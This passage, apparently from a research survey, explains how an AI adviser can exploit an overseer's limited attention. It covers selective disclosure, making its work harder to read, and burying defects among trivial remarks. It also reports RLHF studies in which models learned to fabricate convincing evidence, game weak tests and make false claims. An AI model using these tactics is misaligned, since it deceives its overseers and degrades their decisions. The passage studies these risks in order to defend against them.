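Another design withholds advice until the overseer has recorded her own judgment. This reduced overreliance under time pressure in the alien-medicine experiment. But if only her final answer counts, she can still save effort by recording a careless first judgment and then adopting the AI's. Scoring the first judgment too would give her a reason to make it carefully.

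### Highlighting a few facts

Guo and Spiess study an adviser that selects a few facts about each case for a person with limited bandwidth, rather than making a recommendation. The person can verify these facts, whereas a summary written by a language model may contain errors.

They tested the idea in a simulation using data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St. Paul. An algorithm that chose up to ten features separately for each home cut the simulated readers' loss by more than half compared with showing the same features every time. It also did better than showing all 43 features other than the price. Accurate facts can mislead when they leave out what makes a case unusual. If a house is cheap for a reason that isn't in the records, a list of its good features will push a buyer's estimate too high. The algorithm has all the information about each case, so it can avoid misleading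 facts. This would be harder for an AI without the right answer. The simulated readers also combined facts according to a formula, which real people may not do.

### Choosing which cases a person sees

An adviser can use triage to withhold whole cases. The earlier overseer with λ = 0.4 read nothing when only 50 of 1,000 proposals were defective. Suppose an AI sends her only the 200 most doubtful proposals, which include 40 of the defects. The defect rate among them is 20%, so she reads them and catches 27. The number of defects that get through falls from 50 to 23, including the 10 that the AI did not send her.

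In this model, flagging the 200 doubtful proposals would work just as well, as long as she could see the flags without effort. This agrees with the result for a single issue, since each proposal is either sound or defective and hiding the other 800 gains nothing. In practice, triage means she doesn't have to open those 800, while flags let her look at one if she becomes suspicious.

Guo and Spiess cite a 2026 study in which Tan and co-authors derive the best rule for sending cases to a human reviewer under a fixed budget of effort, and apply it to AI-assisted peer review. They also cite a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in which people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. This gives some support to dividing cases between people and AI. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that the choice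 between a person, an AI and a person with AI advice should depend on how capable the AI is, how much its information overlaps with the person's, and whether the person accounts for that overlap.

A company can send overseers a random sample of the cases the AI holds back to find out how often the AI is wrong about them. Giacchetta and colleagues' method needs something similar, because it can estimate the value of advice only for kinds of cases that people have judged both with and without advice.

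### When the adviser misjudges the reader

The best policy in the three-state example makes the overseer only just willing to read everything, so a small mistake about her κ can undo it. Suppose the AI withholds the right amount for κ = 0.6, but her κ is 0.65. She goes back to learning only a direction, and because the messages are now less informative, her error is 0.280 instead of the 0.222 she would have had with full disclosure. If the AI instead designs its policy for 0.65 when her κ is 0.6, she still reads everything and her error is 0.067. An adviser who is unsure of κ should therefore withhold slightly more than seems necessary, at least in this example.

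Because people differ in how much effort attention takes, one policy for a whole department would suit some better than others. An overseer whose κ is below 0.5 would make no errors with full disclosure, so withholding information can only hurt her.

The adviser also needs to know whether the reader understands its policy. If the overseer wrongly believes that the AI reports everything, she will learn only a direction, as she would with full disclosure. Some of the extreme cases reported as "0" then end up on the wrong side, and her error rises to 0.282. Withholding information therefore does harm in this example unless she knows about the policy, in which case it helps. Guo and Spiess find a similar problem with highlighting. A policy designed for readers who consider why the algorithm chose certain facts can do arbitrarily badly with readers who take the facts at face value. They recommend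 designing for readers who take the facts at face value, partly because the best policy for them is much easier to compute.

### The objection from paternalism

Withholding information to make someone work harder is paternalistic, even if she knows about the policy. In the three-state example with κ = 0.6, withholding reduces the overseer's error by 0.178 but adds 0.218 to her attention cost. If the decision affects only her, she is better off if the adviser discloses everything and lets her choose what to ignore. An AI that helps someone choose her own phone contract has no obvious right to override her view of how much effort the choice deserves.

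But if her errors harm others at least 23% as much as they harm her, the improvement outweighs her extra effort. This will often be true of clinicians and overseers, who are also paid for their attention. Their employer could compensate them for the extra work, for instance by giving them fewer cases.

An overseer may also be responsible for a decision she made without information the AI withheld, and she can't easily challenge the AI's selection if she never sees what it left out. A company could let her open the complete record on request, so that she could still investigate and others could check the selection. But the easier it is to open the record, the less the selection will influence what she reads. If opening it takes no effort, in the model she returns to her old shortcut and makes the same errors as with full disclosure.

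## How an adviser with its own aims can exploit inattention

A well-meaning adviser withholds information to improve the reader's decision. A prosecutor, a salesman or an AI rewarded for every approval benefits from the same decision whatever the facts are. Such an adviser can exploit the reader's inattention without saying anything false, but it must also give her enough reason to read.

### Persuasion when attention is free

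*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies an adviser who must report his findings truthfully but can choose what to investigate. In its example, a prosecutor wants convictions, while the judge values convicting the guilty and acquitting the innocent equally. She therefore convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Before hearing from the prosecutor, she puts the probability of guilt at 30%.

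Suppose there are 1,000 such defendants, 300 of them guilty. If the prosecutor's investigation revealed the truth about each one, the judge would convict 300. The prosecutor gets more convictions from an investigation that implicates all 300 guilty defendants and also 300 of the 700 innocent ones. The judge knows this, but half of the people implicated are guilty, which is just enough for her to convict, so she convicts all 600.

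The prosecutor can't get more than 60% of defendants convicted, because a judge who updates correctly has posteriors that average to her prior, which is a 30% chance of guilt. If each conviction requires at least a 50% chance of guilt, she can convict in at most 30/50, or 60%, of cases. At that limit, she is 50% sure of guilt in 60% of cases and certain of innocence in the other 40%, which averages to 30%.

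The judge reaches 700 correct verdicts, as many as if she had acquitted everyone without listening. She is worse off only compared with full disclosure, but the 300 innocent people she convicts are harmed far more than she is.

Suppose an overseer faces the earlier payoffs of $100 for approving a sound proposal and −$500 for approving a defective one, and 30% of proposals are defective. Without information, she would reject them all. Of every 1,000 proposals, an AI that pursues approvals could truthfully clear all 700 sound ones and 140 defective ones. She would approve all 840, and the company would gain nothing on average, compared with $70 per proposal under full disclosure. If only 10% of proposals were defective, she would approve them all by default, and the AI would do best to reveal nothing.

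In the model, the adviser is committed to a reporting rule that the reader knows. An AI could acquire such a rule in training without anyone intending it.

### Evidence worth reading

The prosecutor's policy fails if listening takes any effort, because the judge gains nothing from his evidence and so has no reason to pay attention to it. Dong Wei analysed this problem for a reader who can ignore any part of what the adviser provides but can't investigate beyond it. In *Competitive Disclosure of Information to a Rationally Inattentive Consumer*, Jain and Whitmeyer (2021) restate his result that the adviser has to make his evidence more reliable but still leaves the reader with less information than she would have absorbed under full disclosure.

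Suppose the judge's cost of attention is k times the expected squared change in her probability of guilt. Let b be the chance of guilt when the prosecutor implicates someone, and a the chance when he doesn't. She pays full attention to an "implicated" or "not implicated" report only if

2b − 1 ≥ k(b − a)²

The left side is the gain from convicting rather than acquitting someone the prosecutor has implicated, and the right side reflects the attention needed to tell the two reports apart. When k is 0.75, the prosecutor's best policy is to implicate all the guilty and just enough innocent people to make b two thirds.

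| k | Convicted | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts with full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 300 | 0 | 700 | 1,000 |
| 0.75 | 450 | 150 | 0 | 850 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 368 | 110 | 43 | 847 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 106 | 32 | 226 | 742 | 750 |
| 2.5 or more | 0 | 0 | 300 | 700 | 700 |

*Calculated for 1,000 defendants, 300 of them guilty, and a correct verdict worth 1.*

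A moderately inattentive judge decides better here than a fully attentive one, because she won't attend to evidence that would leave her indifferent between convicting and acquitting. When attention takes even more effort, she ignores most of what she hears, and the prosecutor gets few convictions.

Dall'Ara (2025), in *Persuading an Inattentive and Privately Informed Receiver*, assumes a cruder kind of inattention. The reader chooses only how likely she is to take in the whole message, not which parts of it to absorb. The adviser always wants her approval. She approves when the expected quality exceeds the value of her alternative, which the adviser doesn't know.

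In a wide class of settings, the adviser's best policy is to report bad cases exactly and lump the good ones together under a single message. Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the adviser knows that the reader's alternative is worth 60. If reading takes no effort, he gives every case above 20 the same favourable message. These cases have an average quality of 60, so she is just willing to approve them, and he gets 80% of all cases approved. If reading takes effort worth 6 points, he has to restrict the favourable message to cases above 40, which average 70. She then approves 60% of cases and gains an average of 10 points on each, which is 6 points per case overall and exactly offsets her effort. If reading takes effort worth more than 8 points, she wouldn't read even a completely honest report.

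The adviser lumps good cases together even when reading takes no effort. When it does take effort, he has to reveal more of the bad cases, and Dall'Ara proves that a small effort has this effect even when he doesn't know the reader's alternative. In the example, the reader is no better off than if she had read nothing, because the adviser adds only enough information to keep her reading. Readers who have almost made up their minds don't read at all.

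Dall'Ara also shows that the adviser gains nothing by asking readers about themselves and offering each a different report, because one well-designed report can produce the same reading and decisions. That result applies when readers choose what to reveal about themselves, so it doesn't cover an AI that has already worked out a reader's alternatives from her past decisions and can tailor its report accordingly.

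### Details that induce mistakes

In the models of Wei and Dall'Ara, the adviser gains by mixing bad cases with good ones. Bloedel and Segal find that when the reader has to decipher the message itself, a misaligned adviser may also distract her with accurate detail about the cases where the two prefer different actions. Their adviser may care only about getting the action taken, or also about the reader's payoff.

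Suppose 300 of 1,000 proposals would each gain the company $300, 350 would each lose it $100, and 350 would each lose it $600. With no information, the overseer would reject them all. Attention costs $100 per nat.

| What the AI reports | Good proposals approved | Bad proposals approved | Average payoff per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only whether the proposal is good or bad | 265 | 8 | $76.70 |
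| The exact gain or loss | 272 | 53 | $76.00 |

*Calculated from the logit formula; payoffs are before attention costs.*

With the simpler report, a "bad" proposal loses $350 on average, so she is careful not to approve one. With exact figures, she is less careful about proposals that lose $100 and approves 15% of them. The AI therefore gets 52 more approvals with the more detailed report, 45 of them mistaken. It could get even more by mixing some of the mildly bad proposals with the good ones, as the prosecutor does.

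The company loses very little, because a rational reader is less careful only where her mistakes do her the least harm. This limits how much an adviser can exploit her, as long as she judges the stakes correctly. If each $100 loss also did customers $1,000 of damage that she ignored, the detailed report would cause them about $49,000 more damage per 1,000 proposals than the simpler one, while lowering the company's payoff by only about $700.

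A friendly adviser may also report exact figures when the stakes are low, so detail alone doesn't reveal an adviser's aims. In Bloedel's example, an online retailer that wants revenue discloses distracting details, which lead customers to buy low-quality products more often.

An adviser may be able to influence how much effort its advice takes to read, as well as what the advice says. *Strategic Obfuscation* (Linhares and Monte, 2025) models a firm that sets how much effort a rationally inattentive consumer needs to process its product information. Whether the firm makes the information hard to process depends on the consumer's prior and payoffs. In the earlier overseer example, when 10% of proposals are defective and a correct verdict is worth 1, the overseer rejects 2.8% of all proposals at λ = 0.4 and none at λ = 0.5. An AI that pursues approvals would therefore benefit from raising λ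 by making its work harder to read. If 90% were defective, she would approve 2.8% at λ = 0.4 and none at λ = 0.5, so the same AI would benefit from being clear.

### Too many messages

A reader can lose out even when no single adviser is trying to confuse her. In *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload* (Persson, 2017), each of several experts benefits if the reader takes the action he promotes, and he can pay to send her a short cue about how promising it is. Reading cues takes attention, and she uses them to decide which actions to examine closely.

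As sending a cue becomes easier, the decision maker at first benefits from having more choice. Then experts with less promising proposals start competing for her attention too, and the average quality falls. Suppose examining a promising proposal is worth 1 to her, examining any other is worth nothing, and reading each cue takes effort worth 0.1. If half the proposals are promising, she needs to read two cues on average to find one, for a net gain of 0.8. If a fifth are promising, she needs five cues and gains 0.5. If only a tenth are, she needs ten cues and gains nothing, so she does better to pick a proposal at random without reading any cues, for an average gain of 0.1.

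Experts who flood a decision maker with proposals don't have to do the extra searching themselves, so each sends proposals without regard to the harm this does to her or to the other experts. She might be better off limiting who can send her proposals, even if that leaves her with less choice.

Persson also considers a single expert whom the law requires to disclose unfavourable facts. He complies, but adds so many irrelevant facts that the decision maker gives up looking for those that matter. A rule requiring an AI to disclose every defect it knows of could fail in the same way if the defects appeared among hundreds of trivial remarks. The rule could also require a clear format, but Persson shows that a firm may then complicate the product itself. For example, it may split the price into many small charges, so that a customer understands each charge she examines but doesn't learn enough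 to change her decision.

In Persson's model, experts can't lie, but they can affect how easily the reader understands them. The reader is worse off because she has to find the relevant facts, an effort that some models of a rationally inattentive reader leave out.

### Knowing the adviser's policy

Formal models of persuasion usually assume that the reader understands the speaker's strategy, as Little (2023) explains in an overview. This understanding protects the reader from doing worse on average than if she had ignored the speaker. It doesn't guarantee that she does any better, since the judge fully understands the prosecutor's strategy and still convicts 300 innocent people.

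Without that knowledge, she could do much worse. If she believed that anyone the prosecutor implicated was certainly guilty, he could implicate all 1,000 defendants, and only 300 of her verdicts would be correct.

Learning an adviser's policy may take attention. Jain and Whitmeyer assume that a consumer learns without effort how much information a firm has made available. But an overseer would have to work out from past cases what an AI tends to omit, which is hard if she never discovers the omissions.

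An adviser may also not follow the policy it announced. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies a reader who can't tell whether a report followed the official rule or the adviser replaced it with a message of his choice. Suppose the rule is to investigate every defendant honestly, but in each case there is a 20% chance that the prosecutor substitutes a report of guilt. The judge then hears that 440 defendants are guilty. She convicts them all, because 300 of them, or 68%, really are guilty. If the chance of substitution exceeds 43%, fewer than half of the reports of guilt are true, and she ignores them all. Audits of an AI's reports could make substitution less likely, provided the AI doesn't behave differently when it expects an audit.

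### Checks of her own

A reader who can investigate independently is harder to persuade. In Matysková's *Bayesian Persuasion with Costly Information Acquisition* (2018), the reader can gather more information, at a cost, after hearing from the adviser. The adviser wants her to take the action it favours and to keep her from looking for evidence that might change her mind. Matysková and Montes (2023) developed this model further.

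Suppose investigating lowers the judge's payoff by λ per nat of information. As in the earlier examples, she stops investigating once she is 73% sure at λ = 1, and once she is 92.4% sure at λ = 0.4. If the prosecutor implicates someone and she is less sure than that, she will investigate the case herself. His best policy at λ = 1 is therefore to implicate 410 people, 110 of them innocent. At λ = 0.4 he implicates 325, 25 of them innocent. She never investigates in either case, but he implicates fewer innocent people because she could.

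The adviser has to make his evidence more reliable to hold the decision maker's attention when it takes more effort to read, but he can make it less reliable when independent checks take more effort.

But easier checks don't always help the reader. Matysková finds that the option to investigate can leave the reader worse off, because it changes what the adviser discloses. Suppose 520 of 1,000 proposals are sound and the rest are defective. An overseer can reject a proposal, run a small trial or approve a full rollout. A trial gains $100 if the proposal is sound and loses $100 if it is defective. For a rollout, the gain is $600 and the loss is $1,100. The AI's reward is 1 for a rollout, 0.72 for a trial and 0 for a rejection.

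If she can't check anything, the AI does best to expose 220 of the defective proposals and recommend a rollout for the other 780. Two thirds of these are sound, which is just enough for her to agree, and the company gains an average of $26 per proposal. If she can investigate for $2,000 per nat, she would investigate any recommended rollout unless she was already 75% sure the proposal was sound. The AI would have to expose many more defects to get rollouts approved, so it mostly recommends trials, which need much less evidence. It recommends a rollout for only 32 proposals and a trial for the other 968, of which 51% are sound. She still doesn't investigate anything, and the average gain falls to $8.

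This example depends on a third option and on numbers that make switching to trials worthwhile for the AI. With only two states and two actions, making checks easier can't hurt her in this way. In either case, the check must be independent of the AI. If an overseer can investigate only by asking the same AI more questions, the AI also controls what she finds.

### Rival advisers

Competition may give advisers a reason to disclose more. In Jain and Whitmeyer's model, two firms each have a product that is good or bad, and a consumer must choose one. Each firm decides how much to reveal about its product. The consumer visits the firms one at a time and chooses how much of each firm's information to take in. This attention reduces her utility by k times the expected squared change in her belief.

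Suppose each product has a 50% chance of being good, a good one is worth 1, and k is 1. If both firms disclose everything, she studies only one product. She learns enough to move her estimate up or down by some amount d with equal probability. If the estimate rises, she buys that product, and if it falls, she buys the other one without studying it. This gains her d/2 and costs her kd², so her best choice is

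d = 1/(4k)

Her estimate therefore ends at 25% or 75%, and she buys a good product 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% if she chose at random.

When two firms compete for an inattentive consumer, neither can gain by withholding information. If the firm she meant to study hides something she wanted to know, she can study its rival instead and choose just as well, and each firm still makes the sale half the time. A single firm would withhold information from her.

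Jain and Whitmeyer prove that full disclosure by both firms is an equilibrium if and only if k is above 1/2 and the chance that a product is good lies between 1/(4k) and 1 − 1/(4k). At k = 1, that range is 25% to 75%. When attention is free, one firm can profit by leaving a little doubt about whether its bad product is bad. A consumer who was certain it was bad would buy from the rival at once, but a consumer with some doubt checks the rival's product first and may find that it is bad too.

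Even when the conditions hold, there is always another equilibrium in which neither firm discloses anything. Consumers expect to learn nothing, so they don't visit and wouldn't notice if a firm disclosed more.

In Persson's model, by contrast, competing experts leave the reader worse informed, but the competition is of a different kind. Jain and Whitmeyer fix the number of firms at two, and the consumer can replace information about one with information about the other. Persson's experts promote separate actions, and more of them enter as sending cues becomes easier. Two AIs that propose rival solutions to one problem are closer to Jain and Whitmeyer's case, and a hundred AIs that send an overseer unrelated requests are closer to Persson's. Competition also protects the overseer less if the AIs are copies of one model or tend to omit the same things.

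### Experiments on AI persuasion

AI systems can change people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 language models. The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI out-persuaded debate champions and raised nearly three times as much in donations as professional canvassers.

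Neither result by itself shows that the AI exploited inattention. Dense arguments may overwhelm people who can't check every claim, as in Persson's model, but they may also persuade careful readers who find the evidence good. People might also take a large number of facts as a sign of expertise. And researchers can't count mistakes in political opinions and donations, because these have no agreed right answer.

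An experiment testing whether an AI adviser can exploit inattention would need decisions with known right answers, such as whether a proposal is sound. One AI could be rewarded for approvals and another for correct decisions, with both using the same facts and making only true statements. Researchers would randomly vary how much participants earned for a correct verdict and whether a neutral marker pointed them to the most important fact. If the AI rewarded for approvals caused more mistaken approvals, and either higher pay or the marker reduced the difference, inattention would be a likely cause. If neither reduced it, misplaced trust or lack of skill would be a more plausible explanation.

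In the example with exact gains and losses, doubling all the overseer's stakes would cut the extra mistaken approvals from 45 to 21. Real participants would probably respond less, since people in other experiments barely reacted to much larger increases in pay, so the marker would be the more sensitive test. Telling another group in advance how each AI was rewarded would show whether knowing an adviser's aims protects people who still don't have time to read everything.

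## Training an AI on the judgments of inattentive people

An AI can learn to exploit inattention even if nobody intends it to. Developers train many AI systems on people's ratings of the systems' answers. If raters reward only what they notice, training favours answers whose faults are hard to notice.

### From comparisons to a reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer shows raters two answers to the same question and asks which is better. The developer fits a reward model, a program that scores answers, to many such choices, and then trains the AI to produce answers with high scores. The usual fit relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

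P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))))

Here r is the score. The log odds of preferring y equal the difference between the two scores, so if raters prefer y 73% of the time, the difference is 1, and if they split evenly, it is 0. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) sets out the standard assumptions that raters make random errors when choosing and that developers pool everyone's choices into one average.

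### Close answers and hidden differences

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, assumes instead that raters are rationally inattentive. The log odds that a rater prefers the first answer are then

η + βΔ

where Δ is how much better the first answer would seem after full consideration. The multiplier β measures attention and equals 1/λ in the Matějka–McKay formula. The default η is the rater's bias towards one answer whatever the facts are, including any effect of order or format. Xing uses the equation as a simplified description of raters, motivated by rational inattention but not fully derived from it.

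If there is no default, raters may split evenly between two answers because the answers are equally good, or because one is much better and raters can't easily tell. In both cases, the Bradley–Terry fit gives the two answers nearly equal scores. The second case matters more for safety because it includes answers that read well but are subtly wrong.

### A visible quality and a hidden one

Suppose raters choose between two answers, exactly one of which is correct. Each answer is either polished or plain. Raters see polish at once but have to read carefully to judge correctness. Choosing the correct answer is worth 1 to the rater, whether or not it is polished. When one answer is polished and the other plain, the polished one is correct 70% of the time, and raters know this. When both are polished or both are plain, each is equally likely to be correct.

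| Answer | True value | Fitted score if λ = 1 | Fitted score if λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished and correct | 1 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Polished and wrong | 0 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Plain and correct | 1 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Plain and wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Calculated from the Matějka–McKay formula, with the score of a plain, wrong answer set to 0.*

At λ = 1, raters choose a polished wrong answer over a plain correct one 84% of the time, so the reward model ranks the wrong answer higher. At λ = 0.4, raters read more carefully and it ranks the correct answer higher. The ranking switches at a λ of about 0.67. The reward model's scores reproduce the raters' choices exactly in both cases, so a developer who checked its fit would find nothing wrong.

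The raters are sensible to rely on polish, because in these pairs it is evidence of correctness. It stops being evidence once training teaches the AI to polish every answer. The reward model still scores the correct answer higher when two answers are equally polished, so an AI that can easily give answers that are both polished and correct will do so. Training on these judgments does harm when the AI doesn't know the answer, or when it has to give up some accuracy to sound better.

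### When every majority is right and the ranking is wrong

If attention differs from pair to pair, it may be impossible to find scores that reproduce the choices exactly. Xing shows that an exact Bradley–Terry fit exists only if the log odds add up to zero around every loop of comparisons, such as A against B, B against C and C against A. Otherwise the fitted scores only approximate the choices. When choices are close to even, the Bradley–Terry fit approaches the least-squares fit to the log odds, with each pair weighted by how often raters compare it.

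This compromise can reverse a ranking. In Xing's example, answer A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. A is long, so comparing it with anything takes effort, while B and C are short. Raters prefer A to B 55% of the time, A to C 55% and B to C 73%. The majority is right about every pair, but with equal numbers of votes on each pair, the fitted scores are 0.52 for A, 0.63 for B and 0 for C, so an AI trained on them would learn to prefer B to A. B's clear win over C raises its score, while A's larger advantage over C has little effect on the votes. Collecting more votes of the same kind would make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

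Xing looked for such loops in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. In 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models, loops accounted for 4.2% of the squared variation in log odds, while chance alone would produce 2.5% on average (p = 0.008). So no single set of scores explains these votes, although the best set loses only 0.0034 bits per vote. Inattention is one possible cause, but pooling people with different tastes and questions can also produce loops. The evidence was also weaker when Xing counted ties as half a win for each model.

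### Why more ratings may not help

We can infer the sum η + βΔ from people's choices, but not η, β and Δ separately. Xing proves that for any set of true values, some combination of attention and defaults would produce exactly the observed choices. We therefore can't find the true values by training a larger reward model or collecting more ratings of the same kind.

Even if the developer knows β and there is no default, low attention makes ratings much less informative. Suppose one answer is better by δ and the developer wants to know which, with a chance of error of at most α. The number of ratings must be at least

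4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²)

With δ = 1, α = 5% and β = 0.1, raters choose the better answer 52.5% of the time, and the developer needs at least 325 ratings. With β = 1, a slightly tighter version of the bound gives a minimum of 4 ratings. Cutting attention to a tenth multiplies the minimum by about 80.

A developer who looks for pairs that split raters evenly, in order to reduce the number of ratings needed, may collect many uninformative pairs. Evenly split pairs are the most informative under the Bradley–Terry model. But in Xing's model, a rating carries at most β²/4 of information about Δ, so a pair is almost useless if it splits evenly because nobody notices the difference.

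Xing also derives a bound that holds when the developer chooses each question based on all the earlier ratings. To pick the right one of 16 possible reward functions with 90% reliability, the ratings must carry at least 1.8 nats of information in total. If β is 0.1 and no answer is better than its alternative by more than 1, each rating contributes at most 0.005 nats, so the developer needs at least 361 ratings whatever the questions are. Choosing questions well helps only if it finds pairs that raters can judge with less effort.

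*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a similar result in practice. Its annotators spent between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each pair. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the initial data hardly improved the reward model, whereas adding carefully curated pairs did improve it. This result is consistent with Xing's argument but does not test it, because curation changes many things besides attention.

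Response times could help distinguish pairs that are nearly equal from pairs whose differences are hard to notice. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was nearer to a target angle. Their choices gave almost no information about the size of the difference, but their average response time fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. Response times may not be as informative for written answers, because a rater who never notices an error may also decide quickly.

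### Learning to work for an inattentive manager

An AI in training adapts to whatever its raters reward. Economists call the party who sets rewards the principal and the party who responds to them the agent. *Solving Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems with a Rationally Inattentive Principal* (Mu, Zheng and Trott, 2022) simulates a manager who sets pay but finds it costly to attend to what workers do, with the cost again proportional to mutual information.

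In the simplest version, the manager decides how pay depends on one worker's output, and the worker then chooses how hard to work. As the penalty on attention rose, pay depended less on output, the manager's profit fell, and the worker was sometimes better off. The link between pay and output weakened fastest when the worker chose effort somewhat randomly, because rewards then influenced the worker less and were less worth attending to.

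In each round of a longer version, the manager sets wages for four workers of unknown ability, who then choose their hours and effort. Output per hour is ability plus effort, so a low-ability worker who works hard can look like a high-ability one. The manager and workers all learn by trial and error. The manager can see total output and hours without using any attention, but observing each worker's output or effort requires it.

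When individual output took attention to observe, wages became more equal and higher on average. The least able workers gained, the most able lost, and profit fell. When effort took attention to observe, everyone worked harder to look more able. Because they all did so, the manager got the extra output with hardly any change in wages. This effect disappeared when individual output also took attention to observe.

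An AI whose raters look only at results has a similar incentive to appear more capable than it is. But the simulated workers' extra effort produced something useful, while an AI may put its effort into looking capable. The simulation also had no human participants, so it shows only what follows from its assumptions.

### Answers that persuade but are wrong

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes errors harder for people to catch. In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer and could check it against the passage. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their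 own tests.

| Task and training reward | Evaluators' error rate before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgments of similar answers | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

*Arranged from the results in Wen and colleagues.*

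Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were barely more accurate. After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few simple tests that evaluators tended to write.

The evaluators used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly more time on the trained model's programs. This looks more like a capacity limit than a choice to save effort. However, the time limits applied to the people who judged the finished models, not to those whose judgments trained them. One reward model was trained on judgments from people who had no time limit. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of training on hurried ratings.

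In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found a more serious problem. The reward models for the question task never saw the passage, and the language model saw so little of it that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. When they reran the version based on Chatbot Arena votes, using the full text, a newer language model and some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two versions.

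Wen and colleagues reply, in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, that they left out the passage to imitate people who lack the time to check a long text. In Xing's terms, a reward model that isn't given the passage has a β of almost zero for correctness, so training can improve only how convincing an answer sounds. Real raters usually judge correctness better than that, but not always by much. Given the passage and three minutes, the evaluators correctly judged only 57–59% of the original model's answers. The experiment is best read as an extreme case, and its figures are a poor guide to ordinary RLHF.

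Later studies support the general concern. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise simulated shoppers who couldn't see the product details. When the shoppers rated the advice immediately, their satisfaction rose during training, but the value of their purchases fell below that of buying nothing. One chatbot falsely claimed that two products had the screen resolution the shopper wanted. Training on ratings given after the shoppers had seen a simulated outcome of their purchase improved both satisfaction and value. A language model supplied the training ratings, but a separate study with people also favoured the delayed ratings. These shoppers lacked information rather than attention, since reading the advice more carefully would not have revealed the false claim.

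In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. It also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites evidence that raters also tend to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, and notes that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it flattered people excessively. People may simply enjoy agreement, however closely they read.

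Careless ratings may not cancel out when developers combine them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that for 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful. They argue that many raters have no settled opinion to report, and more reading time might not change that. A more direct test of inattention would collect ratings of the same answers under short and long time limits, train one AI on each set, and compare the AIs' errors.

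### What help for raters would have to do

Developers can give raters an AI that criticises answers, writes tests or points to the relevant passage. In Xing's model, such help improves the reward only if it raises β on the comparisons that matter. When attention is low, doubling β cuts the minimum number of ratings to about a quarter. Help that only makes raters more suspicious changes the default η instead.

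In the example with polished answers, an aid would have to reduce how often raters choose the polished wrong answer from 84% to below 50%. A warning about polish might achieve that, but it would also make raters reject more polished answers that are correct. Developers should therefore test any aid on pairs where the correct answer is known, with the polished answer right in some pairs and wrong in others. If the aid has raised raters' β, the log odds of choosing the polished answer will differ more between these two kinds of pairs. In this example, the difference would grow from 2 to about 3 or more.

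Raters also need a reason to use the help for checking rather than copy its verdict. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models a company that pays people a bonus for correct answers on planted tasks whose answers it already knows. Paying for the bonuses and planted tasks leaves money for fewer ratings. By Xing's bounds, this is worthwhile if the remaining ratings carry enough extra information. But the errors in the planted tasks must be as subtle as those the company worries about.
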